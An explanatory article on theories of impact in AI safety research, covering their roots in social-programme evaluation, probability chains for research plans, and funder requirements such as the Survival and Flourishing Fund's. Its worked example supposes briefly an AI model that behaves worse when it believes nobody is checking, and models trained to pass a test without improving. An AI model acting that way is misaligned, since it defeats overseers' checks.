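# Theory-of-impact analysis in AI safety strategy

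## What is a theory of impact, and why do AI safety researchers ask for one?

A theory of impact is a stated causal chain from a piece of research to a better outcome in the world. A researcher who writes one says who would use the result, in which decision, and what difference that decision would make. People who work on the risks of advanced AI have increasingly asked for such chains since about 2018, and newcomers now meet the question early. BlueDot Impact's *Personal Theory of Impact visualisation*, a free exercise from a London training company, takes at least twenty hours and ends in a short brief on what the participant would spend six months working on, and why. Established lines of research face the question too. *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends one such line, the formal study of cause and effect, and opens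 with the complaint that few convincing arguments for it are in circulation.

The phrase "theory of impact" adapts "theory of change", a term from the evaluation of social programmes. A theory of change is an explicit account of the steps and assumptions by which an activity should produce a result. Connell and Kubisch's *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* uses Carol Weiss's 1995 definition, a theory of how and why an initiative works. The standard example in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited money and time, is the malaria net. The EA Forum's *Theory of change* entry divides the example into four stages: a charity distributes nets (the activity), households have nets (the output), people sleep under them and fewer catch malaria (the intermediate outcomes), and lives are saved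 (the impact). A good account also makes clear who acts at each step, what evidence supports the step, and how confident the author is in it.

Research fits the same scheme, except that the researcher seldom takes the action that matters. The political scientist Allan Dafoe handles this in *AI Governance* (2020) with a two-stage model in which research produces assets, and those assets later help other people, such as AI researchers, chief executives, generals or heads of state, make good decisions. Assets include technical solutions, a shared perception of a risk, and competent advisers whom officials already trust.

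### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) gives extinction as its example of a catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". People could survive and still suffer such a loss, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship whose AI surveillance made revolt permanently impossible.

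AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants. Andrew Critch, who surveyed AI research areas in 2020, calls succeeding at this impact alignment and trying to do it intent alignment. An assistant that tries to book the flight its user wants but picks the wrong airport is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Alignment in this sense concerns what one system does for whoever instructs it, so an aligned system used by a criminal would do what the criminal wants.

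AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the research on them. Dafoe (2022) uses much the same definition in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook. One example is a law that requires a company to tell a regulator when its model fails a safety test.

A lever is a point at which someone can act to change an outcome. The UK government's *Test and Learn* guidance for officials uses the similar term "leverage point" for a spot in a system where one change can make a big difference. The usual example in AI governance is computing power. If developers make stronger systems mainly by training them with more computation, then a government that controls the sale of chips has some control over who builds such systems. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's review of the field's vocabulary, adds that this lever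 works only as long as frontier AI needs that much computing power.

Backchaining is choosing work by reasoning backward from the end state one wants. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry describes starting from the goal, identifying the step just before it, then the step before that, and so on back to the first steps. The LessWrong essay *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* starts from the goal of lowering the odds that humanity wipes itself out with artificial superintelligence, and works back to two ways of doing so. One is to raise the chance that developers build such a system safely, which is the aim of the more ambitious alignment research. The other is to lower the chance that they build an unsafe one, which is where governance work fits. According to the essay, any such story is unlikely to come true, but writing one is useful because being unable to imagine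 even one concrete way for a plan to help is a bad sign about the plan.

### Why the question comes up in this field

Work can count as AI safety without bearing on existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simple and appealing view on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, though they go on to argue that this view fits badly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Work on self-driving cars qualifies under this view, and Critch also counts it as AI safety, treating existential safety as an extreme special case. A funder who cares mainly about extinction therefore needs to know more about a project than that it counts as AI safety.

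The funder also cannot wait and measure the result. A charity that hands out nets can count them, visit households to see who uses them, and compare malaria cases with those in districts that did not receive nets. Nobody can do this for human extinction. It lies in the future and could happen only once, and a world where research prevented it might look just like one that was never in danger. People can observe things like citations, users and grants along the way, but these are weak substitutes, because a safety test could have many of each without reducing the danger.

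Safety research also depends on other people to act on it. A finding about a dangerous behaviour in AI models makes nobody safer until a developer trains its models differently or a government requires it to, and both may have reasons to do something else. Much of the case for a project therefore depends on the argument that its results will lead to a safer outcome, and the field treats making that argument as work in its own right. For the Future of Life Institute, existential safety research includes setting out technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk, as well as arguing that an existing list of such problems is misguided. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants to name the research direction or other activity they thought would reduce existential risk most, give its theory of change, and say whether it could backfire.

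### A chain worked through

Suppose a small team wants a test for whether an AI model behaves worse when it believes nobody is checking. The team's theory of impact is that developers will run the test before they release a model, hold back any model that fails, and so prevent a catastrophe the model would have caused. The example and its numbers are invented. Five things have to happen for this to work, and someone has to do each of them.

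| Link | Who has to act | Chance, given the earlier links | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found: the team devises a test that works | The team | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Published: the test comes out in a form that others can run | The team and its employer | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Believed: safety staff at the developers repeat the results and trust them | Developers' staff | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Adopted: developers run the test and agree to hold back a model that fails | Developers' management | 0.6 | 0.13 |
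| Sufficient: the test catches the dangerous model, and holding it back averts the harm | Developers, and their rivals | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The chain is conjunctive, meaning it works only if every link holds, so its probability is the product of the five, 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. Although each step is more likely than not, the whole chain fails about twelve times in thirteen. For an even chance overall, each link would need a probability of about 0.87. Critch gives a far longer chain of the same kind. If society carries out some AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic, then being just 55 per cent sure that all million are safe requires being about 99.99994 per cent sure of each.

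The last link is easy to forget because the work feels finished once somebody adopts it. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives a historical example. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with the threshold set at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. In the terms of the table, the government had adopted the measure, but it did not suffice.

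Laying out the links also changes where effort looks worthwhile. Raising the probability of any one link from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the probability of the whole chain from about 0.08 to about 0.12. A team that already has a decent test might therefore do better to spend three months helping one developer install it than improving it slightly.

Few people would rely on a single chain. Suppose three teams pursue three different results, each through its own five-link chain with an overall probability of success of 0.078. The chance that all three fail is 0.922³, or about 0.78, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.22. This higher chance of success is most of the case for a varied research portfolio. But the calculation assumes that the three routes are independent, and in practice they seldom would be.

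### What the sum leaves out

Suppose the three routes are one test with three possible users, such as a developer, a regulator and an insurer. The routes then share the first three links and differ only in adoption and sufficiency. The shared links all hold with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. If they do, each user's remaining two links hold with probability 0.36, and at least one of the three pairs holds with probability 0.74. The overall chance of success is about 0.16, down from 0.22 for three independent routes. If the users also watched one another and tended to decide alike, it would fall toward 0.08.

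Correlation inside a single chain can push the estimate the other way. The 0.6 for adoption is the chance that developers adopt this test once it works, is public and has convinced their own staff. The share of all published safety tests that developers adopt is lower, since most of those tests never convinced anybody. Using 0.3 for that reason would wrongly halve the estimate for the whole chain. The number of links is also partly a matter of taste. If an analyst splits adoption into "management approves" and "engineers actually run it", the two probabilities have to multiply to 0.6, which makes them about 0.77 each if they are equal. Leaving both at 0.6 would lower the total even though the plan hasn't changed. Having too few links is also a problem. The EA Forum entry lists the single step "government introduces and enforces regulation" among its common mistakes, since a government could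 easily do one without the other.

A probability of success also does not account for harm. A company whose model passes the test might release it sooner, or engineers might train models against the test until the models pass it without behaving any better. If there were a 0.05 chance of a side effect that did as much harm as success would do good, the net figure would drop from 0.078 to 0.028. The interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* presumably added their question about backfiring for this reason. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on evaluating policies, includes possible unintended effects in its basic diagram of a theory of change. It also recommends writing out the "negative programme theory", all the reasons why the steps might not happen.

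The size of the effect matters as well as its probability. A project with a 0.078 probability of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point reduces that risk by 0.078 points in expectation. A project with a 0.5 probability of cutting it by a twentieth of a point reduces it by 0.025. On these numbers the first project is about three times as good, but someone who compared only the probabilities would pick the second. The size of the effect should exclude what would have happened anyway, which the UK government lists among the standard questions for an impact evaluation. If another group would have published the same test six months later, the team's contribution is only six months of earlier use.

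### How this differs from ranking problems

Effective altruists have another, better-known tool for deciding what to work on, and it is easy to confuse the two. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave them definitions that multiply together:

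- importance is the good done for each per cent of a problem that people solve;
- tractability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that one extra person or dollar brings.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. In a hypothetical field of 200 people, one more person increases resources by 0.5 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem, and each 1 per cent solved is worth 1,000 units of good, the newcomer adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 units.

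Such a calculation applies to a whole problem. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours compares global health, on which the world spends about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, where spending to tackle it is under $100 million. It concludes that factory farming is over a thousand times more neglected. The comparison doesn't cover any particular charity, or which minister or company would have to act. 80,000 Hours also warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

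A theory of impact follows one line of work within a single problem, step by step. The two tools overlap on tractability, which is an average over all the projects that extra people or money would support, both promising and hopeless. The 50 units in the example are such an average. A newcomer who joins a project whose result no developer or government would ever use will contribute roughly nothing, and nobody could tell this from the field's score.

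## Where does the method come from?

A single overall score can hide the step at which a plan fails, a problem that evaluators of social programmes were complaining about decades before anyone applied the method to AI. A typical study of a training scheme compared employment among people who had enrolled and people who had not. When the difference was disappointing, the comparison did not show why. Evaluators call this the "black box" problem. *Unpacking Black Boxes* (Astbury and Leeuw, 2010) describes it as looking mainly at a programme's effects and hardly at all at how they come about.

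*The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, has a toy example in which a programme gives each participant seven apples a week to reduce their visits to the doctor. Suppose the participants still see their doctors as often as before. The apples may never have arrived, the participants may have given them to their children, or they may have eaten them all and been no healthier. Each failure needs a different remedy, but counting doctor's visits doesn't show which one occurred.

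### Opening the box

Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research* distinguished implementation failure, in which staff never carry out the intended activities, from theory failure, in which they do but the activities don't have the desired effect. In *Evaluation Research* (1972), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators study a programme's theory directly. Her example was a scheme in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the pupils' reading. The visits might work through the teachers, who would understand the home culture better and teach in terms familiar to the children. They might work through the parents, who would learn what the school expected and encourage homework and attendance. Or a teacher might notice a health problem and get the child help. Weiss drew these routes as a diagram and urged evaluators to collect data on every link. She told this history in a 1997 article,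 which Rogers (2007) revisited in *Theory-Based Evaluation*.

Others developed the idea in the 1980s. Joseph Wholey wanted evaluators to check, before a study began, whether a programme's reasoning gave it a decent chance of reaching its goals. Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi argued that the theory should come from social science, and that plausible-sounding steps were not enough. Chen's 1990 book *Theory-Driven Evaluations* made the approach prominent.

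Administrators meanwhile took up a simpler tool, the logic model, which is usually a row of boxes for inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impacts. For a training scheme these might be money and trainers, classes, people who complete the course, people in work, and less poverty. Aid agencies use a related tool, the logical framework or "log-frame", and the US Agency for International Development had training materials for it by 1971. A logic model shows the order of events but usually doesn't explain how one leads to the next. Weiss's 1997 article gives the example of a contraceptive counselling programme that reduces pregnancies. The counselling may work by increasing women's knowledge, by giving them more confidence in dealing with their partners, or by weakening a taboo. A manager who assumed the cause was knowledge might replace the counsellors with a leaflet, and would lose the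 effect if the cause was really confidence.

### Weiss's fifteen steps

By the mid-1990s American foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve health care, schools, housing and employment in one poor neighbourhood all at once, with residents helping to run them. Evaluators could not randomly assign residents to something that covered the whole neighbourhood. The Roundtable on Community Change at the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, took up the problem and published a book on it in 1995. According to *TOC Origins*, a short history on a website that the Roundtable set up with the consultancy ActKnowledge, Weiss's chapter in the book popularised the phrase "theory of change".

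Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, proposed that evaluators write out a programme's assumptions in as much detail as possible and then check them as the programme ran. She demonstrated with a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, which teaches a trade along with habits such as punctuality. For the scheme to work, fifteen things have to happen:

1. The organisers offer training for attractive jobs in places that young people can reach.
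2. News of the training gets to them.
3. They sign up.
4. They attend regularly.
5. Those who need a stipend, or perhaps child care, get it while they train.
6. The trainers teach well, and teach skills that employers want.
7. The trainers turn up regularly and give helpful advice.
8. The trainees learn the skills and the work habits.
9. They absorb the knowledge and make the values their own.
10. They look for jobs.
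11. Jobs with adequate pay exist in the areas that the training covered.
12. Employers hire them.
13. They do the work well.
14. Their employers support them.
15. They stay, and become regular workers with good earnings.

Weiss then went through the places where such chains break. Teaching can be poor. Young people are hard to recruit, and many of those who enrol drop out or attend erratically. The promised jobs may not appear, because the skills don't match the market or employers won't hire the trainees, and many who do find work soon leave it. For such reasons, she wrote, even the best programmes raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent compared with people who don't take part. Policymakers had hailed a welfare-to-work scheme in San Diego as a great success when, after two years, employment was about 6 per cent higher among its participants than in a control group. After five years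 the difference had shrunk.

One would expect small gains from such a long chain. If each step held for nine in ten of the people who reached it (an invented figure), only about a fifth of the entrants would reach the end, and some of them would have found work anyway. Not every step is strictly necessary, since a trainee with an unhelpful employer can still keep the job, but most are hard to do without.

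All fifteen steps also depend on the assumption that young people lack jobs because they lack skills and good habits. Weiss listed other explanations that the designers might have rejected or never considered, such as a shortage of entry-level jobs with prospects, a lack of transport, or illegal activities that pay more for less work. If the main cause is a shortage of jobs, the scheme could go exactly to plan and still do little more than change which young people get the few openings.

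### Why bother with the steps?

Weiss gave several reasons for evaluating programmes this way. Evaluation budgets are small, and a written theory helps evaluators spend them on the assumptions that matter most and are still in doubt. It also makes results easier to combine. A generation of anti-poverty programmes had rested on similar assumptions, but their evaluators used such different measures and follow-up periods that the findings were hard to add up. Writing down the theory also requires staff to say what they think they are doing and agree on it. Weiss imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to show that they know their numbers and colours before anyone praises them. The two could undermine each other's work without noticing why.

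The last reason was that people already have stories about poverty, for example that the poor want to work but the jobs have gone, and Weiss thought evidence for or against such a story would influence opinion more than an isolated result. She gave no example of this happening. Evaluators had carried out only a few large studies of this kind, and she called it premature to make "grandiose promises".

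Weiss also tried the method on the community initiatives, reading their documents and extracting seven assumptions. The initiatives assumed, for example, that around half a million dollars a year per community would make a significant difference, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more. They assumed that public agencies would coordinate their services, although every study of coordination that she knew of had found it extraordinarily difficult. They also assumed that help for adults would benefit children, but a mother who found a job might have to leave her children with a neglectful relative. Weiss raised these doubts without collecting new data, by writing the assumptions down and comparing them with earlier studies.

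### The difficulties she expected

Later in the chapter Weiss described problems of theorising, measurement, testing and interpretation. She expected many staff to dislike having their practice analysed, because they worked by intuition and empathy. Colleagues would also discover that they disagreed, which she thought would be painful but eventually good for the programme. Publishing a theory also carries political risk. Community leaders don't always want to reveal their intentions, and a well-meant assumption can insult the people it concerns. Evaluators can face similar pressure to test only the explanations that suit the current political agenda.

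Even an agreed theory may be hard to measure. Counting how many trainees turn up is much easier than telling whether caseworkers have stopped seeing themselves as enforcers of agency rules and begun to act as advocates for their clients. A loosely worded theory may also be compatible with almost any data. Weiss therefore wanted a theory to state both what it assumes and what it does not, so that evaluators could settle what would count as a step failing. Finally, even if a theory seems to explain a programme's success in one neighbourhood, some of that success may be due to local conditions that nobody measured, in which case the next neighbourhood will copy the programme without getting the result.

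### What evaluators did with it

Weiss was among the first to check how the method worked in practice. For her 1997 article, she and a graduate student, Jo Birckmayer, inspected about thirty evaluations that could be said to use a theory. Many included no data on the crucial parts of the theory. For instance, one programme tried to reduce disorder in schools by changing how the schools worked as organisations, but its published evaluation did not look at the organisational changes. Birckmayer and Weiss later examined six published studies more closely. The method had been useful in some of them, for example by identifying unnecessary parts of a programme. Six studies is a small sample, but none of the original theories was completely right, even though the people who wrote them knew their programmes and had data to correct the theories with.

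Larger reviews followed. Coryn and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Theory-Driven Evaluation Practice From 1990 to 2009*, compared 45 evaluations with the principles set out by leading writers on theory-driven evaluation, and used the results to check claims by the approach's critics and supporters.

Sebastian Lemire, an evaluator at the research firm Abt Associates, and three colleagues reviewed 131 published evaluations to see how the evaluators had developed their theories. In 60 per cent, the evaluators made no explicit use of social science theory. In 17 per cent they cited such a theory without explaining how they had used it, and in 23 per cent they built on one. Chen and Rossi's demand has therefore had limited effect, at least in published work.

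The harshest critic was Daniel Stufflebeam, who wrote in 2001 that there was little to recommend the approach because "doing it right is usually not feasible". Rogers disagreed, pointing to evaluators who had compared several theories of health behaviour against one another. But she conceded that many health campaigns still relied on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes attitudes and so behaviour. She also conceded that many evaluators simply asked "Did this happen?" of each box in a logic model, which doesn't establish that one box caused the next.

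Some evaluators also defend black-box evaluation, which judges a programme by its results without examining how it works. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a commentary in an evaluation newsletter, agrees with the philosopher Michael Scriven in defending it. Someone choosing between two cars needs to know which performs better, but not how they work. The commentary acknowledges that administrators do need to know how a programme works if they want to expand some parts and cut back others.

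### From evaluation to funding

Rogers noted that many funders had begun to require a logic model or programme theory with each proposal. At that stage the programme has produced no data, so a reader can judge only the reasoning. Connolly and Seymour (2015), in *Why Theories of Change Matter*, looked for the reasoning in nine education projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. One of the foundation's programmes, worth $160 million, paid for partnerships between schools and universities to raise achievement in mathematics and science. Its call for proposals did not explain why partnerships would do this better than other approaches. The public summaries of the three partnership projects in the sample, which received roughly $20 million to $30 million each, were nearly interchangeable and gave no reasons either. The full proposals may have contained more, but the pattern suggests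 that applicants will repeat a funder's theory back to it.

Britain's Department for International Development began working formally with theories of change in 2010 and soon commissioned a review. For that review, *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people in 25 organisations. They had no single definition, and several called the theories they had seen superficial. Many had watched the log-frame decline from a summary of a long discussion with the people a project affected into a compulsory template. People used its assumptions column for whatever seemed too hard, and Vogel's example of a bad entry is "Policymakers will read the research." The interviewees feared that theories of change would decline in the same way if donors made them mandatory. Vogel judged it too early to tell whether the expected benefits were real.

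In an encouraging case from the review, the department's team in the Democratic Republic of Congo was planning new roads. It admitted that earlier schemes had built roads without clear evidence of development afterwards, and asked what else would have to happen for development to follow. As a result, the team planned for maintenance, tied the roads to a wider stabilisation strategy, and included research throughout because so little data existed. The review doesn't yet show whether this better plan led to better results. Some of Vogel's interviewees had also volunteered or been recommended, which probably favoured enthusiasts.

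### Links that someone could check

Despite these troubles, evaluators had a running programme to study. They could count who enrolled, who stayed and who found work, and in San Diego they could compare participants with a control group for five years. Weiss's 1997 article describes a programme that tried to prevent drug use among adolescents by involving their parents. Its evaluators found that parents were difficult to engage, and that those who came did not believe their children's friends used drugs and so did not monitor the friendships. Designers can use that result to see which step to repair. Researchers in Arizona went further with a programme for bereaved children. They developed it over repeated rounds and measured the children's symptoms along with four things they expected to help, including parental warmth. Tracking the steps cannot rule out every other explanation, as Weiss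 acknowledged, but it can show that an expected step did not occur.

Evaluators can sometimes stop measuring before the end of the causal chain. Evaluators of programmes to help people quit smoking, for example, measure how many people quit but not the effect on disease, because other research has already shown that quitting improves health. Effective altruists took up the method for AI safety, where researchers have no comparable evidence that a safety test will avert a catastrophe.

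## How did it become a requirement for grants and career choices in AI safety?

The phrase "theory of change" reached effective altruists by at least two routes, neither of which started with AI. One was through Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and political activist, and another was through Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to found new charities.

In his blog post *A Theory of Change* (10 September 2008), Swartz complained that most campaigns' plans lack the middle steps. Al Gore, for example, had told Americans that they could solve the climate crisis by writing a letter to the editor. Campaigners could list the first steps, such as the letter, and the last steps, such as switching to alternative energy, but they seemed to expect a miracle in between. He wrote that non-profits call the missing plan a theory of change, and that such plans are rare because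 they are so hard to devise.

Swartz returned to the subject on 14 March 2010 in *Theory of Change*, the essay that later writers quote. He wrote that he was increasingly convinced that effective people differ from ineffective ones in "their skill at developing a theory of change". To cut the American defence budget, for example, a blogger would naturally write a post about it and an academic would publish papers. Swartz called this approach a theory of action, because it starts from what a person already knows how to do.

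Swartz used "theory of change" to mean backchaining, or working backward from a goal one question at a time. For Congress to pass a smaller budget, majorities in both houses would have to vote for it and the president would have to sign it. Politicians would have to see the cut as serving beliefs they already hold. They wouldn't listen to a stranger, so the activist would first need to find and persuade people they trust. Swartz stopped there, still some way short of anything his audience could do the next day.

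A reader, Seth Finkelstein, pointed out that working back through the questions might show that nobody knows how to do the thing, or that trying would be very risky. Learning this would still save some wasted effort, but Swartz's essay doesn't allow for the possibility. His only evidence for his claim about effective people was his own examples.

The argument later appeared on LessWrong, where *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* credits Swartz with explaining what is wrong with a common way of choosing a career, which is to list possible jobs and pick the one that looks most like helping. A commenter replied that Swartz himself had helped to develop RSS, a format for following many websites at once, and that nobody could have planned all its consequences. *Focusing on what matters* (Glade, 2025), a set of workshop slides for non-profit staff, quotes Swartz's remark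 beside passages from two effective altruists, Michael Aird and Aidan Alexander.

### Two diagrams in 2020

In *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?*, posted on the EA Forum on 22 July 2020, Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2020) asked whether such organisations drew flowcharts linking their work to the outcomes they cared about. He had seen only two. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, had published one in October 2019 after going through Charity Entrepreneurship's training. The other came from Convergence Analysis, a small research group that aimed to improve the long-term future. Aird had recently left the group and had helped to draw its diagram. It omitted the arrows showing which activities were meant to lead to which outcomes, partly because there were so many that they would have cluttered the page.

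Aird thought drawing a diagram could show researchers that pursuing a fascinating question would not lead to any outcome they wanted. It could also help them work out whose decisions they needed to influence, and so what to write and whom to meet. At Convergence, it had helped the staff choose measures of progress, because they could assess some of the intermediate steps even though nobody could directly assess whether the group had improved the future. The drawbacks he listed were the time it takes, the chance that it clarifies nothing, and the danger that people consider only the paths they have drawn.

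The most discouraging reply came from Max Daniel, who shared Aird's enthusiasm. He thought nearly every organisation should plan its strategy explicitly and usually in public. But he had found that people running research organisations in effective altruism tended to disagree, sometimes so strongly that the disagreement decided which job he took. They believed they had already thought about strategy in their ordinary work and that a formal exercise would not be worth the time. Daniel shifted his own view somewhat toward theirs. He was reporting an impression and named no organisations, but he gave examples of problems he thought planning would prevent. In one, managers wanted to measure a programme's effect after some years and found that nobody had recorded how the participants were doing at the start.

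Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation in a young field, defended the sceptics. He argued that such an organisation should hire people for their ability to set priorities, and that those people think about paths to impact every day. When someone asked him to write a theory of change, his reaction was "Who is this for?" He expected the document to be too simple to be useful, but accepted that it might help a larger organisation or one whose staff disagreed about its aims.

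Yet Gloor had once done something very similar. He listed things his organisation could accumulate, including money, influence and supporters with expertise in computer science, and judged how useful each would be in futures where different interventions turned out to matter most. A colleague helped him weight the results by probability and turn them into a heat map. The exercise clarified his objections to the organisation's 2015 and 2016 strategy, and major changes in 2017 reflected his conclusions. He never published it, partly because he feared outsiders would think the organisation was treating people as instruments.

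Other replies addressed whether anyone should require these documents. Aird relayed Owen Cotton-Barratt's remark that a person's best written version of a plan can be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". A commenter, ddavies, suggested that so few existed partly because a researcher who shows that a project leads nowhere may endanger her colleagues' funding and her own job. Matt Lerner had just finished a project with one of the ten largest American foundations, where staff expressed everything as a diagram because leadership had ordered it. He saw pages crammed with small boxes that few people would read. He still thought small diagrams were valuable and suggested a limit of about twenty boxes. Aird concluded from this that leaders should perhaps offer good examples and encourage people to try the exercise, without making it compulsory.

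The Happier Lives Institute gave the thread's best evidence that writing a theory could change what an organisation did. Its director, Michael Plant, called the process painful. Afterwards the staff surveyed the people they hoped would use their measures of well-being about what was holding them back, and based the year's research agenda on the answers. Like Gloor's case, this is an insider's account, and it shows that the organisation's plans changed, not that its results improved.

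### From advice to expectation

Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship said his organisation strongly recommended a theory of change to every charity it trained, including research organisations, and drew one for each idea it investigated. Aird asked whether he would advise the same for work on the long-term future, and Savoie replied "Yes" sixteen months later, in November 2021.

By December 2020 Aird had counted six research organisations with something like a public diagram, although he had not searched systematically. In November 2021 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group of two people, published large diagrams of how forecasting and evaluation might do good. Ozzie Gooen, one of the two, found that the diagrams had helped the pair agree but would be hard for outsiders to follow.

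Teaching materials on theories of change followed. In May, Siegmann (2022) posted a reading list to the EA Forum, *Collection of resources/reading about (constructing) theories of change*. That September, Aird (2022) taught the exercise in a workshop, *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*. Charity Entrepreneurship meanwhile ran its own training for researchers. Its course page *Theories of change* warns that people underestimate how hard the work is, and that anyone who finds writing one easy is probably overlooking something.

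In 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship turned its teaching toward funders. Much of its advice covered the qualities described earlier, such as naming who acts at each step. It also advised charities to keep to a few activities, revise the theory as they learn, and use it to decide what to measure. It thought a common mistake was to end the theory before the real goal, for example at more vaccinations instead of better health. Its example of a poor theory was a research plan to review the literature, find insights that seem useful, and publish them, with no step in which anyone uses them. It thought the Happier Lives Institute's diagram was much better, but still wanted it to spell out the steps between hearing about research and acting on it.

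The advice to foundations was to expect a clear theory from every applicant. Alexander, who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, compared such a theory to a business model in a passage that Glade quotes. A firm with a bad idea soon loses money and closes, while an ineffective charity "may limp along for years without having any impact". This is a good reason for funders to examine plans closely, especially in AI safety, where nobody can observe the final outcome. It is a weaker reason to think that a written plan will reveal which projects are bad. Charity Entrepreneurship was slow to follow its own advice. It published a theory for its main training programme only in July 2023, and had still not written one for its grantmaking.

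Students get the method as advice. Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics, teaches it mainly through a recorded workshop by Aird, who was by then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its *Creating a Theory of Change* recommends starting a theory of change at the beginning of a project, and spending ten minutes practising on any piece of research. The student describes the problem and who else is working on it, the changes the research should bring about, what she will produce, and what she is assuming at each stage. Effective Thesis calls this one of the most important things a student can do to make research more valuable, and says universities often don't teach it.

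A student's own career can count as the impact. She might choose a thesis to find out whether research suits her, to gain expertise, or to earn a credential, and Effective Thesis treats her future self as one of the people who might use the findings. A student testing whether she is good at research would put most of her effort into getting detailed criticism, while one trying to change a ministry's policy would talk to its officials early and write them a short brief. Counting career benefits lets a beginner use a theory of change even if no official will ever read her thesis, but it also means almost any thesis can have one.

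Effective Thesis also recommends backchaining for well-defined problems, such as making a vaccine, and forward-chaining for young fields whose future difficulties nobody can predict. Its advice on young fields relies on Dafoe's model of research as a source of assets. Students don't have to follow this advice, and BlueDot Impact's exercise applies only to people who take it, but at least one large AI safety funder requires applicants to answer the question.

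### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) is a website that organises donations to groups concerned with humanity's survival, and it describes itself as "not a grantmaking entity". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding its 2026 round. The fund estimated that the round would distribute $20 million to $40 million, an estimate that includes themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

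The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* has a compulsory question headed "Plan for impact". Applicants must describe their "organization's plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" in one to three sentences, using at most 1,000 characters. The plan must work through things they will do in the next few years, and they must explain how the money fits into it. The fund accepts a very short answer if it makes sense. It kept the same wording in its later *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which it has since replaced. In the 2026 round, organisations, including universities, may submit several applications if each has a distinct team, "plan for impact, and budget".

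The hypothetical team with the safety test could answer in three sentences, saying that it will build the test, that developers will use it to hold back dangerous models and so make a catastrophe less likely, and that the grant will pay two researchers for a year. This would satisfy the question without explaining how the test would reach the developers' staff, why they would trust it, or what would persuade a company to delay a product. The fund asks for a goal and the activities meant to serve it, and lets applicants decide how many of the steps in between to describe.

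Applicants must also state how confident they are that they will use the money according to their spending plan, and the fund suggests wording such as "I'm 60% sure that <X>, and 80% sure that <Y>". In the evaluators' terms, these probabilities describe the risk of implementation failure. The short form has no such question about theory failure.

Applicants to the fund also attach a longer document on the organisation's history and how its plans relate to the fund's mission, and they may add up to three links that the advisers will find "legibly impressive and interesting". They report salaries, available funds, recent donors and failed attempts to raise money, and explain how their plans would change if they received, say, half the sum. Reviewers then give each application their own numerical evaluation. The reviewers therefore make most of the judgement about impact, with the three sentences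 as a starting point.

Before a full review, an application normally needs a speculation grant, a quick payment that any one of a group of trusted people can approve. Of the applications fully reviewed in past rounds, more than 95 per cent had received one. The approvers weigh the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning, so one person's opinion of the plan can matter a great deal.

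### How old is the habit?

People in the field often date the demand for theories of impact to the years after 2018, but Weiss, Swartz and researchers in international development were using the phrase well before then. Research to Action's *Theories of Change* (2012) introduces a conversation between Duncan Green of Oxfam and Simon Batchelor of the Institute of Development Studies, recorded on 31 July 2012 after a workshop on the subject at Britain's Department for International Development. The link to international development may have put some people off. A commenter on *Are you working on a research agenda?*, a guide from the EA Forum, had met organisations that associated theories of change with large development projects and so thought them too stodgy for an exciting new initiative.

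| Date | Use | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Weiss's chapter popularises the phrase | American social programmes |
| 2008 and 2010 | Swartz publishes his two posts | American politics |
| July 2012 | Research to Action records the London conversation | Development research |
| Before 2017 | Gloor compares proxies for impact in private documents | Effective altruism |
| October 2019 | The Happier Lives Institute publishes its diagram | Effective altruism |
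| July 2020 | MichaelA knows of two research organisations with diagrams | Effective altruism |
| Second half of 2021 | The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a plan for impact | Grants, including AI safety |
| May and September 2022 | Siegmann lists reading and Aird teaches a workshop | Research training |
| July 2023 | Charity Entrepreneurship publishes a theory for its training programme | Charity training |

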